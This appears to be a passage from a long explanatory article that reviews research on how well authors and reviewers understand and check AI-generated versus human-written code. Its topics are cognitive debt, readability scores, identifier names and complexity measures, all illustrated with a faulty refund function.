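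That sum leaves out the faults people missed, which rose from 11.5% to 20% of the total. In a real invoice calculator, one missed fault could easily take up more than ten minutes. The person who saves the time may also not be the one who later has to repair the code.

The small tasks probably understate how much forgetting matters. A single method fits on one screen, so someone who has forgotten it completely can reread it in a minute or two. In a large program, they would also have to work out which other parts depend on the method and what behavior those parts rely on. Three participants who noticed little or no difference in the experiment expected the difference to grow with the size of the task. Participants also took the test in the same session as the programming, so it is hard to predict what people would remember after a month.

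The choice of model also limits the result. Oertel and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, run on their own hardware to protect participants' data, and switched off its reasoning mode to get faster answers. Given only the description of the grade problem, the model never produced a correct solution on the first attempt in ten trial runs. Participants often had to correct it, which made them engage with the code. A current coding agent would probably solve all three problems outright, giving participants less reason to read the code. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model could also have the opposite effect, because it might write code closer to what the developer expects.

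### A reviewer has usually not seen the code

Whether a colleague or a model wrote the code, a reviewer who opens the colleague's pull request is normally in the same position as the participants who searched unseen code. The drop from 88.5% to 80% therefore describes what an author loses by using a model, not the extra difficulty that a reviewer faces.

The experiment also cannot show whether unseen generated code is harder to understand than unseen human code. Oertel and colleagues took the prepared solution to the line-break problem from a widely used Java library but generated the other two prepared solutions with a model. One participant argued that human code is easier to understand and gave the unseen code as an example, but that code had also come from a model.

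An author's weaker understanding of the code can still affect the reviewer indirectly. Traditionally, at least one person in a review had written the code, could explain each line, and was well placed to spot faults. When the author has accepted an agent's work without much reading, there may be no such person. This would explain why Newman and colleagues' respondents more often met authors who could not explain a change.

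A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an author checks the code before submitting it, a reviewer then checks it with the same care however it was written, and each finds faults at the rates in the experiment. If the author wrote the code alone, about 4% of the faults get past both people (0.115 × 0.331). That rises to about 7% if the author wrote it with a chat model, and to about 11% if the author barely looked at what an agent produced and checks it as unseen code.

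These percentages are too optimistic for real work, because a fault that is hard for the author to see is often hard for the reviewer too. The difference between the percentages is more useful. It gives some support to the measure that Newman and colleagues' respondents chose most often, expecting authors to review their own code first, but it also suggests that this check is weaker when the author did not really write the code.

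### Cognitive debt

This shortfall is an example of the cognitive debt that worried Newman and colleagues' interviewees. Oertel and colleagues adopt Tavantzis and colleagues' definition of cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between how well a person or team understands their software and how well they need to understand it for present or future work. The name builds on Ward Cunningham's 1992 comparison of releasing immature code to borrowing money, since both give speed now and a burden later.

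The size of the debt depends on the work ahead. Forgetting how the invoice calculator works only matters if the developer has to work on it again. Passing tests does not remove the debt, since every solution in the experiment had passed its tests before participants searched it for faults. Some researchers also use the term for a decline in people's skills or mental engagement. That is a separate problem, because a skilled developer can still know little about a particular program.

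Oertel and colleagues summarise several related experiments, most of which point in the same direction:

- Shen and Tamkin asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI assistance scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had left the writing of code to the assistant.
- Qiao and colleagues gave 15 participants tasks in an existing codebase. GitHub's Copilot assistant improved their performance but not their understanding of the code. People who often checked its output understood more.
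- Alakmeh and colleagues found no major overall difference in understanding among 21 participants. However, those who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it.
- Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent users scored substantially lower on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for.

Balepur and colleagues' result matters most for current practice because it suggests that Oertel's chat-based experiment may understate the loss from agents. The other studies have small samples, and learning a library is a different task from reviewing a code change.

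Older research suggests that the loss may be avoidable. In experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, people who stored information outside their heads did better at the immediate task but worse on a surprise memory test. When the researchers warned participants about the test, this memory disadvantage almost disappeared, even for those who had to rely on external storage. Authors who know that a reviewer will ask about their code may likewise pay more attention to it, though these experiments did not test that.

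### Does the text itself read worse?

To judge code separately from who wrote it, researchers need human and generated solutions to the same problems. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, collected 2,735 Python tasks, 1,000 from open-source projects and 1,735 from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. Each task came with a solution that a person had written before 2022, when few programmers used language models. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, then solved the same tasks.

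A formula, rather than people, rated these solutions for readability. Ye and colleagues trained it on 360 other pieces of code that people had labelled as readable or unreadable. The score depends on the wording of names and comments, the layout, the variety of symbols and the visual shape of the code. On the labelled examples, its ratings matched the human labels 74% to 78% of the time, depending on how many features it used.

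The generated version scored higher in 57% of the comparisons with project code and 51% of those with human LeetCode solutions. The LeetCode solutions were a demanding standard because the researchers had chosen the one with the most votes for each puzzle. Overall, generated code scored higher by a statistically significant but small margin. Its scores also varied more from task to task, so a reviewer might find it less consistent even if the average is similar.

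A formula that doesn't match people's judgments on about a quarter of examples could miss a real difference. The result is good evidence against a large gap in surface readability, but it doesn't show that people understand the two kinds of code equally well.

Two of the researchers read 1,000 pairs of solutions to find out why the lower-scoring one in each pair had done worse. For each task they used the highest-scoring generated solution, so they saw the models near their best. Human code most often lacked comments or had an inconsistent style. The most common problem in generated code was excessive complexity, such as needless intermediate steps, and the second most common was comments that only repeated what the code already made plain. Generated code also called unfamiliar libraries without explanation, used several variables for one purpose, and contained too many blank lines. The formula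 had already chosen the worse solution in each pair, so the researchers could explain its scores but did not check them independently.

These problems add to the reviewer's work in different ways. If a comment is missing, the reviewer has to work out the reason for a line. If a step is unnecessary, the reviewer may spend time looking for a reason that does not exist.

Better prompts made the generated code only a little more readable. Claude 4.6's code scored higher for readability when the request included a description of the desired style or a list of things to avoid, but the contents of the prompt accounted for less than 30% of the variation in scores.

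### Shorter code with parts missing

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, made a much larger comparison, using 787,562 functions from open-source projects. They had models write a new version of each function from its description, name and inputs. The table gives the average number of lines and the average cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through the code. For simple code, this equals the number of decisions plus one.

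| Language | Lines: people | Lines: models | Complexity: people | Complexity: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Java | 14.1 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| C | 26.4 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

The generated functions were also more alike. Improta and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict each symbol in a function from the few before it. After they replaced all names and values with placeholders, generated code was easier to predict than human code in all three languages. Readers might benefit from such regular patterns once they have learned them, but the study only analyzed the code automatically and did not test readers.

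The generated functions were shorter and simpler, and a standard maintainability score rated them higher than the human-written ones, but that score rises automatically as code gets shorter. Improta and colleagues think much of the difference in length comes from missing behaviour, such as the handling of errors, unusual cases and invalid inputs. This is an interpretation, because they did not run the functions.

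Suppose a model wrote the refund function from earlier but left out the two lines that refuse a request made before delivery. The function would shrink from twelve lines to ten and lose one of its three decisions, so its complexity would fall from 4 to 3. It would also start granting refunds for parcels that had not yet arrived, because a negative number of days is less than 30. Each remaining line would be as clear as before, but the reviewer would have to notice that the check was missing. Improta and colleagues advise reviewers of generated code to look for missing checks, unhandled cases, fixed values that should not be fixed, and leftover debugging code.

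The main comparison used old models, including GPT-3.5, and newer ones may not show the same pattern. When Improta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 600 tasks on which earlier models had done badly, its functions averaged 99% of the human length in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. Automated tools flagged about as many defects in its code as in the human versions, but they found possible security weaknesses in 30.2% of its functions and 22.7% of the human ones. The change in models may also explain why Ye and colleagues found too much complexity where Improta and colleagues found too little. Ye and colleagues were also describing problems in the less readable cases, and a set of functions can be short on average even when some contain needless steps.

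An older comparison gives a clearer reason for caution about judging code by automated scores. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems with human ones using SonarQube, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns. SonarQube flagged fewer bugs in the generated code, and its estimates of the time needed to fix the code were usually lower. The cleanest results came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on sample solutions.

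They then ran 15 solutions of each kind. All 15 human solutions worked, compared with eight from GPT-4o with a plain prompt and seven from the specially trained model. That model's code had the fewest warnings but failed most often. Models have since become far more reliable. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, each of the five models solved about 95% of the LeetCode tasks. The tool's warnings were also a poor guide to what would trouble a reader. One warning it rated "critical" was for a human solution that loaded a library and never used it.

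### When someone else has to change the code

A more direct test is to ask developers to work on the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI*, an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their plan before collecting the data.

About half of the participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned one of these solutions to each of another 75 developers, who extended it without AI help. These developers all worked on code that somebody else had produced, much as a reviewer does, so the experiment compares AI-assisted and unassisted code for readers who are equally unfamiliar with both.

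In a study by Borg and colleagues, developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for those who received code written without AI assistance. The difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The quality of the code the two groups wrote did not differ significantly either. The study found no consistent sign that AI assistance had made the code harder to maintain.

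The study also could not rule out a moderate penalty. The second stage had 75 developers instead of the planned minimum of 128, which left only about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half of the participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. The developers who used AI in the first stage had preferred to work that way, and they included more beginners in Java, which might have made their code worse for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

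The data come from late 2024 and early 2025, before coding agents became common. No participant handed the whole task to an agent, so a person had shaped each solution to some degree. Every solution had passed its acceptance tests before anyone extended it. The second group had to understand the code well enough to build on it, but nobody counted how many existing faults they noticed.

In the first stage, however, four of the developers who used AI added more than 2,000 lines each, whereas nobody working without it added more than 660. The largest solution had 10,788 new lines, about 90% of which were documentation comments, tests and a large library. It received one of the highest scores for code quality, but a reviewer would still have had to decide which lines to read.

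### Why reviewers can still have reason to complain

These results are compatible with most of the complaints that Newman and colleagues recorded. Problems such as oversized pull requests and pressure to hurry can exist even when each function is as readable as one a person would have written. Respondents also reported no clear change in how often code broke conventions, which is consistent with the small style differences that Ye and colleagues measured.

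The complaint that generated code is more often subtly incorrect is harder to compare with these studies. It fits the idea that models sometimes leave out checks, since a missing check does not make the remaining code harder to read. It could also be that authors review the code less carefully. AI-labelled pull requests merged more slowly in the study by He and colleagues, possibly in part because authors had to study the code before answering comments.

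Reviewers have to judge how a change fits the rest of the codebase, so studies of single functions miss some of the difficulties they face. A generated function might be clear but duplicate an existing one, sit in the wrong part of the project, or add a feature that nobody requested. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect excessive dependence between parts of a program because they examined each function alone.

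A reader's expectations also affect how hard code is to understand. Eight of Oertel and colleagues' participants, mostly the less experienced ones, said that generated code was hard to follow because it differed from what they or another person would have written. They described unfamiliar functions, compact syntax, or more detail than they wanted. The reviewers Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed also worked faster when a change matched the solution they had pictured. A formula that scores only the text cannot detect this mismatch, because the same function may look familiar to one team and strange to another. Generated code could therefore be as readable as human code on average but still be harder for its particular reviewers, especially if it doesn't follow their usual names and structure.

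## Do better names make code easier to check?

Programmers can rename a variable or function without changing what the program does, so names are among the easiest parts of code to improve. They are also much of what a reviewer reads. According to figures cited in Avidan and Feitelson's *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, names make up about a third of the separate symbols and two thirds of the characters in large open-source projects.

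In several experiments, descriptive names helped people understand code faster. There is much less evidence that they help people find more faults, and a misleading name can be worse than a meaningless one. All the experiments below with human readers used human-written code.

### How a name guides the reader

A name gives the reader an expectation to check the code against. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt illustrate this in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* with a login function that ends by checking `username == user and password == user`. The second comparison looks odd because it compares a password with a user. With letters in place of the words, the check becomes `u == u1 and p == u1`, and nothing looks out of place until the reader works out what each letter stands for.

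Names also help readers group details into chunks. Someone who sees `drawCell(a, b, c, d, e, f)` has six unrelated inputs to remember. If the inputs are named `x, y, size, r, g, b`, most programmers will see a position, a size and a colour, and have only three things to remember.

But a name can only expose a fault in something it describes. The original refund function has clear names, yet none of them describes what should happen on day 30.

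### The refund function with different names

Here is the same function, with the same fault, but with single letters as names.

```python
def f(a, b):
    """Decide whether the customer is owed a refund."""
    if a.c:
        return False
    if b < a.d:
        return False
    e = b - a.d
    g = e.days
    if g < 30:
        return True
    else:
        return False
```

Because `days` is Python's own name, the reviewer can tell that `g` is a number of days, but not what date the days are counted from. `a.d` could be the date of the order, the dispatch or the delivery. The reviewer can't compare the ninth line with the policy until they look that up in another file. This version's one advantage is that it looks unfamiliar, so the reviewer is less likely to assume it is right.

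Now suppose the author keeps the original names and also names the limit:

```python
    last_refund_day = 30
    if days_since_delivery < last_refund_day:
        return True
```

The fault is now visible within two lines. The name marks day 30 as the last day for a refund, but `<` excludes it. A reviewer could notice the conflict without having read the policy. They still have to think about the operator, but the name draws their attention to day 30.

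A different name can hide the same fault:

```python
    first_day_too_late = 30
    if days_since_delivery < first_day_too_late:
        return True
```

This version is the easiest of the three to approve by mistake, because the name and the comparison match but are both wrong. A reviewer who checks one against the other will find no error. Only a reviewer who compares the number with the policy will see that day 31 is the first day that is too late.

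Nobody has tested these versions on readers, but Avidan and Feitelson observed something similar. One of the Java methods in their experiment reverses part of a list and stops just before a position called `endIndexExclusive`. Six developers first read the method with letters in place of its variable names. Until the researchers revealed the name, all six missed that the method excludes the end position, even though the code subtracts 1 to exclude it. One had noticed the subtraction from the start "but did not treat it right".

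### Words, abbreviations and single letters

Hofmeister and colleagues asked 72 professional C# developers to search six short functions for errors. Three had a logic error and three had a syntax error, such as a missing bracket. Each developer saw some functions with full words as names, some with abbreviations such as `rqs` for `request`, and some with single letters. Comments above the shortened versions explained what each name stood for.

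Developers found an average of 0.78 logic faults a minute when names were words, compared with 0.65 when they were abbreviations and 0.66 when they were letters. They were about 19% faster with words, a small to medium effect. The median search took 84 seconds with words and about 100 seconds with either alternative. The type of name made no significant difference to finding syntax errors, which suggests that words help people understand what the code means rather than see the text more easily.

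The experiment measured how quickly developers found errors, not how many they missed. Every function contained an error, the developers knew it, and the researchers excluded anyone who needed more than three attempts to find one. Reviewers usually don't know whether the code contains an error. Hofmeister and colleagues suggest that good names might help more when developers haven't been told there is an error, but they did not test this.

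Schankin, Berger and Holt found a similar benefit in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*. Java developers located logic faults about 14% faster when names were longer and more descriptive. The benefit was clear only for the more experienced developers, perhaps because a precise name helps most when the reader already knows the concept behind it.

Other experiments found no benefit. *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Scanniello and colleagues in which full names did not help novices find and fix faults. *Meaningful Identifier Names* (2017) reports no significant difference in people's ability to modify functions with different variable names. Readers may compensate for poor names by taking more care, which would make them slower without making them miss more. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier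 Names* (2021) describes developers who worked more methodically when names were abbreviated and rarely expanded the abbreviations.

The kind of abbreviation probably matters too. Hofmeister and colleagues kept only the first three consonants of most words. An earlier experiment by Lawrie and colleagues used milder abbreviations, such as `isPriNum` for `isPrimeNumber`, and participants did about as well with these as with full words. Programmers also learn common short forms, such as `i` for a loop counter, so replacing every `i` with a longer name would probably help very little.

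### When the name is wrong

Avidan and Feitelson took six methods from popular Java libraries, hid the methods' own names, and asked nine professional developers to explain what each method did. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names from the start. The others first saw letters in place of those names, and the researchers then revealed the real names in two stages. Avidan and Feitelson had not set out to study misleading names.

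The original names clearly helped with three of the methods. One method finds the first match for any of several pieces of text. Developers who had its original names from the start understood it in 2 to 7 minutes, while those who began with letters in place of the names took 12.5 to 22 minutes.

The original names in two other methods misled developers. One method replaces individual characters in a text, but the names of its inputs, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, suggested an ordinary search for a whole phrase. Three of the four developers who saw these names from the start said early on that the purpose was fairly clear, and two of them never corrected their mistake. Everyone who began with letters instead of names got it right. In the other method, a variable called `targetSting`, a misspelling of "target string", held a number. One developer with the original names gave up after 21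 minutes and another answered incorrectly, while everyone who began with letters succeeded.

These results come from a handful of people, so they can't show how often names mislead. The developers who began with letters also saw the misleading names eventually. Seeing them later may have protected these developers, because they had to study the logic before they could guess the answer from a name, whereas a reviewer normally sees the names first.

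In 79% of cases, developers said the names of a method's inputs helped them more than the names of variables inside it. Inputs appear on the first line and shape how people read the rest, so a misleading name there may do the most harm.

### What misleading names do to cognitive load

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers' Cognitive Load*, Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues measured the mental effort of 25 students as they searched code for deliberately inserted faults. The students wore an fNIRS headband, which monitors brain activity, while an eye tracker recorded which words they were reading. Each student searched three Java methods of roughly 30 to 40 lines, each with a one-line fault.

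The researchers gave some versions of the code misleading names and comments. For example, they added "set" to the name of a method that looks something up, gave a list of texts the singular name `potentialString`, and wrote a comment that described the method as finding the last match, although it finds the first. They also added a comment about a condition that the code never checks, and several students spent time looking for that check.

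Load was significantly higher on the misleading versions, with almost no overlap between the two sets of average readings. It was highest on the misleading words themselves but also rose on the rest of the code, as if one bad name had made the whole method harder to follow. But the comments changed along with the names, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from names alone. An earlier paper, *The effect of poor source code lexicon and readability*, reported the same result for the first 15 of these students, so it isn't independent confirmation.

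The effect on finding faults was much less clear. Of the students who completed a search, 13 of 17 found the fault in the normal version and 10 of 15 found it in the misleading one. At the normal version's rate, 11 or 12 of those 15 would have found it, so the difference is one or two people and could easily be chance.

When the code had misleading names as well as poor layout and structure, only 7 of 17 participants found the fault, but average cognitive load did not rise significantly. Four students showed lower load than on normal code, and none of them found the fault. The researchers concluded that the code had misled them. A reviewer may therefore find badly named code easy because they have settled on the wrong explanation of it.

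Another fNIRS study followed 28 participants through the whole process of debugging, including editing and running the code. The way names were built changed participants' cognitive load but did not significantly affect how long they took or whether they succeeded. Being able to run the code may have helped them recover from a confusing name. Reviewers often only read the code, so they may not get the same help.

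### Naming the steps of a calculation

An author can also add names by splitting a long calculation into parts. For example, the refund function stores the number of days in `days_since_delivery` before comparing it with 30. This makes each line simpler but gives the reader more lines to connect.

Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021), in *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, tested whether naming intermediate results makes code easier to understand. They wrote six mathematical functions in three versions each. One version computed the result in a single expression, another stored intermediate results under meaningless names such as `tmp1`, and the third used meaningful names such as `mean`. The 113 participants, most of whom had worked as programmers for at least three years, showed their understanding by suggesting a name for each function.

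Meaningful intermediate names made a clear difference for only one function, which checks whether a triangle has a right angle. The share of correct answers rose from 31.0% with the single expression to 72.8% with the meaningful names. This was also the hardest function to begin with. Results barely changed for the two easiest, which sort a list and test for prime numbers. For two other functions, splitting the calculation but using meaningless names seemed to make understanding slightly worse.

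Cognitive load theory predicts this pattern for hard and easy logic. The pattern also suggests that reviewers gain little from an extra variable unless its name is informative. In the refund function, `days_since_delivery` is probably informative enough to justify the extra line, but `elapsed` adds little meaning.

### One word for one concept

Programmers rarely choose the same name independently. Feitelson and colleagues described programming problems to 234 students and professionals and asked them to name parts of the solution. For a typical item, the chance that two people would pick the same name was 6.9%. But most people could usually understand a name someone else had chosen, so having several names for the same thing is more of a problem for a reader than any single name.

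Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024) repeated this work with different methods in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*. They showed people real code with the names removed instead of describing a problem. The chance of agreement on a name was again low, at 6.0%. They also confirmed that experienced developers choose slightly longer names than students, although names were shorter overall than in the original study.

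The original study found that people chose better names when they followed three steps: decide which concepts the name should include, pick a word for each, and combine them. In the 2024 reproduction, judges rated names an average of 6.2 out of 10 when people followed these steps, compared with 5.6 when people had no instructions. Simply telling people that long, detailed names are better did not raise the score. For the refund limit, the useful step is deciding to include the concept "last", which leads to `last_refund_day` and reveals the fault.

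The reproduction confirms the findings on how people choose names and how to choose names that judges rate as better. Its participants did not search code for faults, so it is not evidence for or against the 19% gain in speed that Hofmeister and colleagues measured.

Since people so rarely agree on names, a codebase with many authors will end up with different names for the same concept unless the team has a convention. Suppose the shop's code uses `delivery_date` in the refund function and `received_on` in the warranty code, and a coding agent then adds `fulfilled_at`. The reviewer has to find out whether the new name refers to when the parcel arrived or when it left the warehouse. If parcels take three days to arrive and the function counts from departure, a customer who asks for a refund 28 days after delivery is treated as being on day 31 and refused, even with the faulty sign corrected.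 If the team had agreed on one name, the reviewer could skip this question or would at least notice that `fulfilled_at` was new.

*Identifier Name Similarities* (Wong, Abe and colleagues, 2025) reports inconsistent naming in five open-source Java projects. One project used both `db` and `conn` for a database connection. Another had `agentName` for a single name and `agentNames` for a set of them, so a reader who missed the final "s" would misunderstand what the variable held. The same name can also refer to unrelated things in different places.

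Wong and colleagues did not test readers, so the harm from these similarities has been argued but not measured. Two experiments offer small signs that singular and plural names matter. In the experiment by Fakhoury and colleagues, one student realised afterwards that a plural name had made them think of a single value as several. In Avidan and Feitelson's experiment, two developers who saw the letter `b` in place of `searchStrs` missed a mark in the code showing that the input could hold several texts.

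Similar names are not always a problem. Deliberate reuse of one name for one role was among the three most common kinds of similarity in all five projects, and a naming convention should produce such reuse. A tool that flagged all similar names would therefore raise many false alarms. A reviewer needs to know whether two things with similar names are meant to be the same.

### Names that a model chose

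Language models usually write names as full, plausible words, so generated code should already have most of the advantage of words over single letters. Asking a model for longer names would probably add little. It matters more whether the names accurately describe the code and match those already in the codebase.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested human readers on names chosen by a model. A useful experiment would compare how many reviewers find the fault in the same function when its names are a model's, a person's or deliberately precise.

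Existing work looks at the models instead. *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing and Improving Method Names* (2025) evaluated four models on 496 method names from scientific code. All four favoured names that begin with a verb, which is good practice, but the verb can still be wrong. According to the blog The Shape of Code, a single model is likely to name things more consistently than a group of developers would. That is plausible, but a model's names can be consistent with each other and still differ from the words a particular team uses.

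Misleading names can also affect the next model that reads the code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found in stress tests that models' understanding of code is sensitive to confusing names. An agent asked to extend the refund function might therefore rely on the name `first_day_too_late`, as a hurried reviewer would, and repeat the mistake elsewhere.

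Fluent names can also mislead reviewers, because they may repeat the request without describing the code. Feitelson and colleagues found that people tend to reuse words from a task's description when naming things. When an English description mentioned a "benefit", nearly everyone used that word in their names, while a Hebrew description led to more variety. If coding agents do the same, an agent asked for a 30-day refund window might name a function `is_within_refund_window` even if the comparison inside it is wrong. A name that states the limit, such as `last_refund_day`, would give the reviewer something specific to compare with both the policy and the `<`.

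## Does simpler code structure help reviewers find faults?

Reviewers often ask programmers to rearrange a function's conditions or split up a crowded line, which can be done without changing what the function computes. In *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews*, Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2024) read 2,401 comments that reviewers had left on particular lines of code in open-source Java projects. They judged that more than 42% asked for changes to make the code easier to understand, such as clearer documentation, a better name or the removal of unnecessary code. They examined 385 of these comments more closely and found that programmers had accepted 83.9% of the suggestions and later reversed only two.

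It is less certain whether simpler structure also helps reviewers find faults. Measures of complexity predict reading time and people's ratings better than they predict correct answers, and readers often do no better when experimenters rewrite the same logic more simply. The best evidence in favour is a 2026 experiment in which reviewers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

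### Counting decisions and counting nesting

Cyclomatic complexity, the number of decisions plus one, gives every decision the same weight wherever it appears. Here is the refund function, still with its day-30 fault, with each condition nested inside the one before:

```python
def is_refund_due(order, request_date):
    """Decide whether the customer is owed a refund."""
    if not order.already_refunded:
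        if request_date >= order.delivery_date:
            elapsed = request_date - order.delivery_date
            days_since_delivery = elapsed.days
            if days_since_delivery < 30:
                return True
    return False
```

The flat version is the original function without its unnecessary `else`:

```python
def is_refund_due(order, request_date):
    """Decide whether the customer is owed a refund."""
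    if order.already_refunded:
        return False
    if request_date < order.delivery_date:
        return False
    elapsed = request_date - order.delivery_date
    days_since_delivery = elapsed.days
    if days_since_delivery < 30:
        return True
    return False
```

Each version makes three decisions, so both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. But in the nested version, a reviewer who reaches the comparison with 30 has to remember that two other conditions hold. To find out what happens on day 30, they have to follow the failed comparison out of three blocks to the last line. In the flat version, they can check each earlier condition and then forget it.

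SonarSource, which makes the SonarQube code scanner, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to capture this difference. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) describes its rules. Each break in the code's straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, adds a point, plus another point for every level of nesting around it. A run of logical operators such as `and` also adds a point. Shorthand that merely condenses several statements adds nothing.

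The nested version therefore scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and the flat version scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. An author could lower the score further by putting everything into one expression:

```python
    return (not order.already_refunded
            and request_date >= order.delivery_date
            and (request_date - order.delivery_date).days < 30)
```

| Version | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity |
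|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Flat | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Single expression | 5 | 3, if each `and` counts as a decision | 1 |

The reviewer must still compare three conditions with the policy and notice the same wrong sign, so the single expression is not six times easier to check than the nested version. It also loses the name `days_since_delivery`, and neither measure reflects that loss.

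Deleting a necessary check also lowers the scores. Removing the lines that refuse a request made before delivery would reduce the flat version's cognitive complexity from 3 to 2, but it would add a second fault to the function. Improta and colleagues suspected that the functions generated by the older models were short partly because they lacked such checks.

Changing the structure can also introduce errors. To flatten the nested version, the author has to change `>=` to `<`. If they wrote `<=` instead, the shop would refuse refunds requested on the day of delivery. Muñoz Barón and colleagues warn that rewriting well-understood code takes time and can create new defects.

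### What the scores predict about readers

Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study by Scalabrino and colleagues that compared 121 measures with how well professional developers understood code. The measures covered the code itself, including line counts and cyclomatic complexity, as well as its documentation and the developers' experience. No single measure captured understandability, even after the researchers enlarged the sample, but combining several worked somewhat better. Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a small but statistically significant link between features of the code and how well people understood it.

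SonarSource first judged its cognitive complexity measure by whether developers fixed the code it flagged, and reported a 77% acceptance rate across 22 open-source projects. That shows developers were willing to act on the warnings, but not that the flagged code was hard to understand. Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested the measure against data from ten earlier studies, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations. People took longer to understand code with higher scores and tended to rate it as harder to understand.

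Results were mixed for correct answers and physiological signs of effort. Of these outcomes, correct answers come closest to finding faults. A team that rewrites its highest-scoring functions can therefore expect reviewers to read them faster and like them more, but has less reason to expect fewer mistakes. The datasets came from studies published by 2019, so the code predates the spread of coding agents.

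In an introductory Java exam, Kasto and colleagues found that cyclomatic complexity and depth of nesting were linked to how well students worked out a program's output by hand, but not to how well they explained its purpose in plain English. A reviewer of the refund function needs both skills, to trace what happens on day 30 and to know what the shop intended. Less nesting might help with the tracing, though an exam for beginners is weak evidence about experienced reviewers.

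Peitek and colleagues looked for similar links in the brain, using fMRI while people worked on comprehension tasks. They took reduced activity in certain areas as a sign of concentration. People appeared to concentrate harder on code that scored higher on DepDegree, which counts steps that depend on values set earlier, and on Halstead's measures, which count operators and the values they act on. They appeared to concentrate less on code with higher cyclomatic complexity. Peitek and colleagues cautioned that the sample was small and that they had not chosen the code to test these links.

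If the pattern is real, reviewers may find it harder to follow values through a function than to follow its branches. Flattening the refund function would then remove only part of their work, because they would still have to trace `days_since_delivery` back to `elapsed`, and `elapsed` back to two dates.

Many complexity scores also rise with length. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension”*, found that the number of lines in a method correlates strongly with earlier measures of comprehension and may explain some earlier results. Long methods take longer to read and usually contain more conditions, so a link between complexity and reading time may have little to do with nesting. The nested refund function has fewer lines than the flat one but would score higher on cognitive complexity.

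Length may not distort every study, however. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues, 2023) examined the weaknesses that researchers reported in 95 experiments. Program length was among the three weaknesses mentioned most, along with participants' programming experience and how researchers measured comprehension. Yet only 31 of the 409 mentions of any weakness cited supporting evidence, and the review concluded that the effect of many supposed weaknesses depends on the study.

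### Rewriting the same logic

Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by giving people different versions of the same logic. Cates and colleagues describe two such comparisons. Ajami and colleagues compared nested `if` statements with single logical expressions and found no significant difference in how well people understood them. Wiese and colleagues gave similar pairs to novices, who said the single expression was more readable but did not perform significantly better with it.

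The nested and single-expression versions of the refund function differ in much the same way. These results suggest that readers might understand both about equally well, despite cognitive complexity scores of 6 and 1. They don't rule out that simpler structure helps when code is more deeply nested and a reader has more conditions to remember, or when reviewers are tired or short of time.

In Cates and colleagues' experiment on naming intermediate results, splitting up a calculation without adding meaningful names helped only with the hardest function. Spartan coding, by contrast, removes as many variables, control statements and characters as possible. Cates and colleagues knew of no experiment on whether this makes code easier to understand.

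Smaller choices have produced conflicting results as well. The last three lines of the flat refund function could become a conditional expression, which chooses between two values on one line:

```python
    return True if days_since_delivery < 30 else False
```

Oliveira and colleagues cite an experiment by Gopstein and colleagues in which people wrongly predicted what such one-line code would output. Langhout and Aniche tested much the same thing but saw no such confusion. Practitioners surveyed by Medeiros and colleagues thought the choice between the two forms made no difference.

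Reviewers disagree about which structure is easier to understand, too. In one project that Oliveira and colleagues examined, a reviewer asked the author to replace an `if` statement with a conditional expression to make the code easier to understand. In another, a reviewer asked for the opposite change for the same reason. Style guides also conflict. Google's Java guide calls for braces around a block even when it contains a single statement, while the Linux kernel's guide leaves them out.

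Neither form of the conditional has a clear advantage, so a reviewer of the refund function would do better to check whether 30 days is included. Automatic style checkers can settle some questions of form before a person reads the code, but four popular ones covered less than 30% of the understandability problems reviewers had raised.

A complexity score may also overstate the effort of reading repetitive code. Suppose the shop had ten kinds of product, each with its own refund limit and its own `if` statement. Cyclomatic complexity would count all ten decisions equally, but a reader who understood one would probably need only a moment for each of the others. A reader moving that quickly could easily miss one statement that uses `<` where the other nine use `<=`. Putting the ten limits in a table and writing the comparison once would leave only one operator to check.

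### Complex code and incorrect revisions

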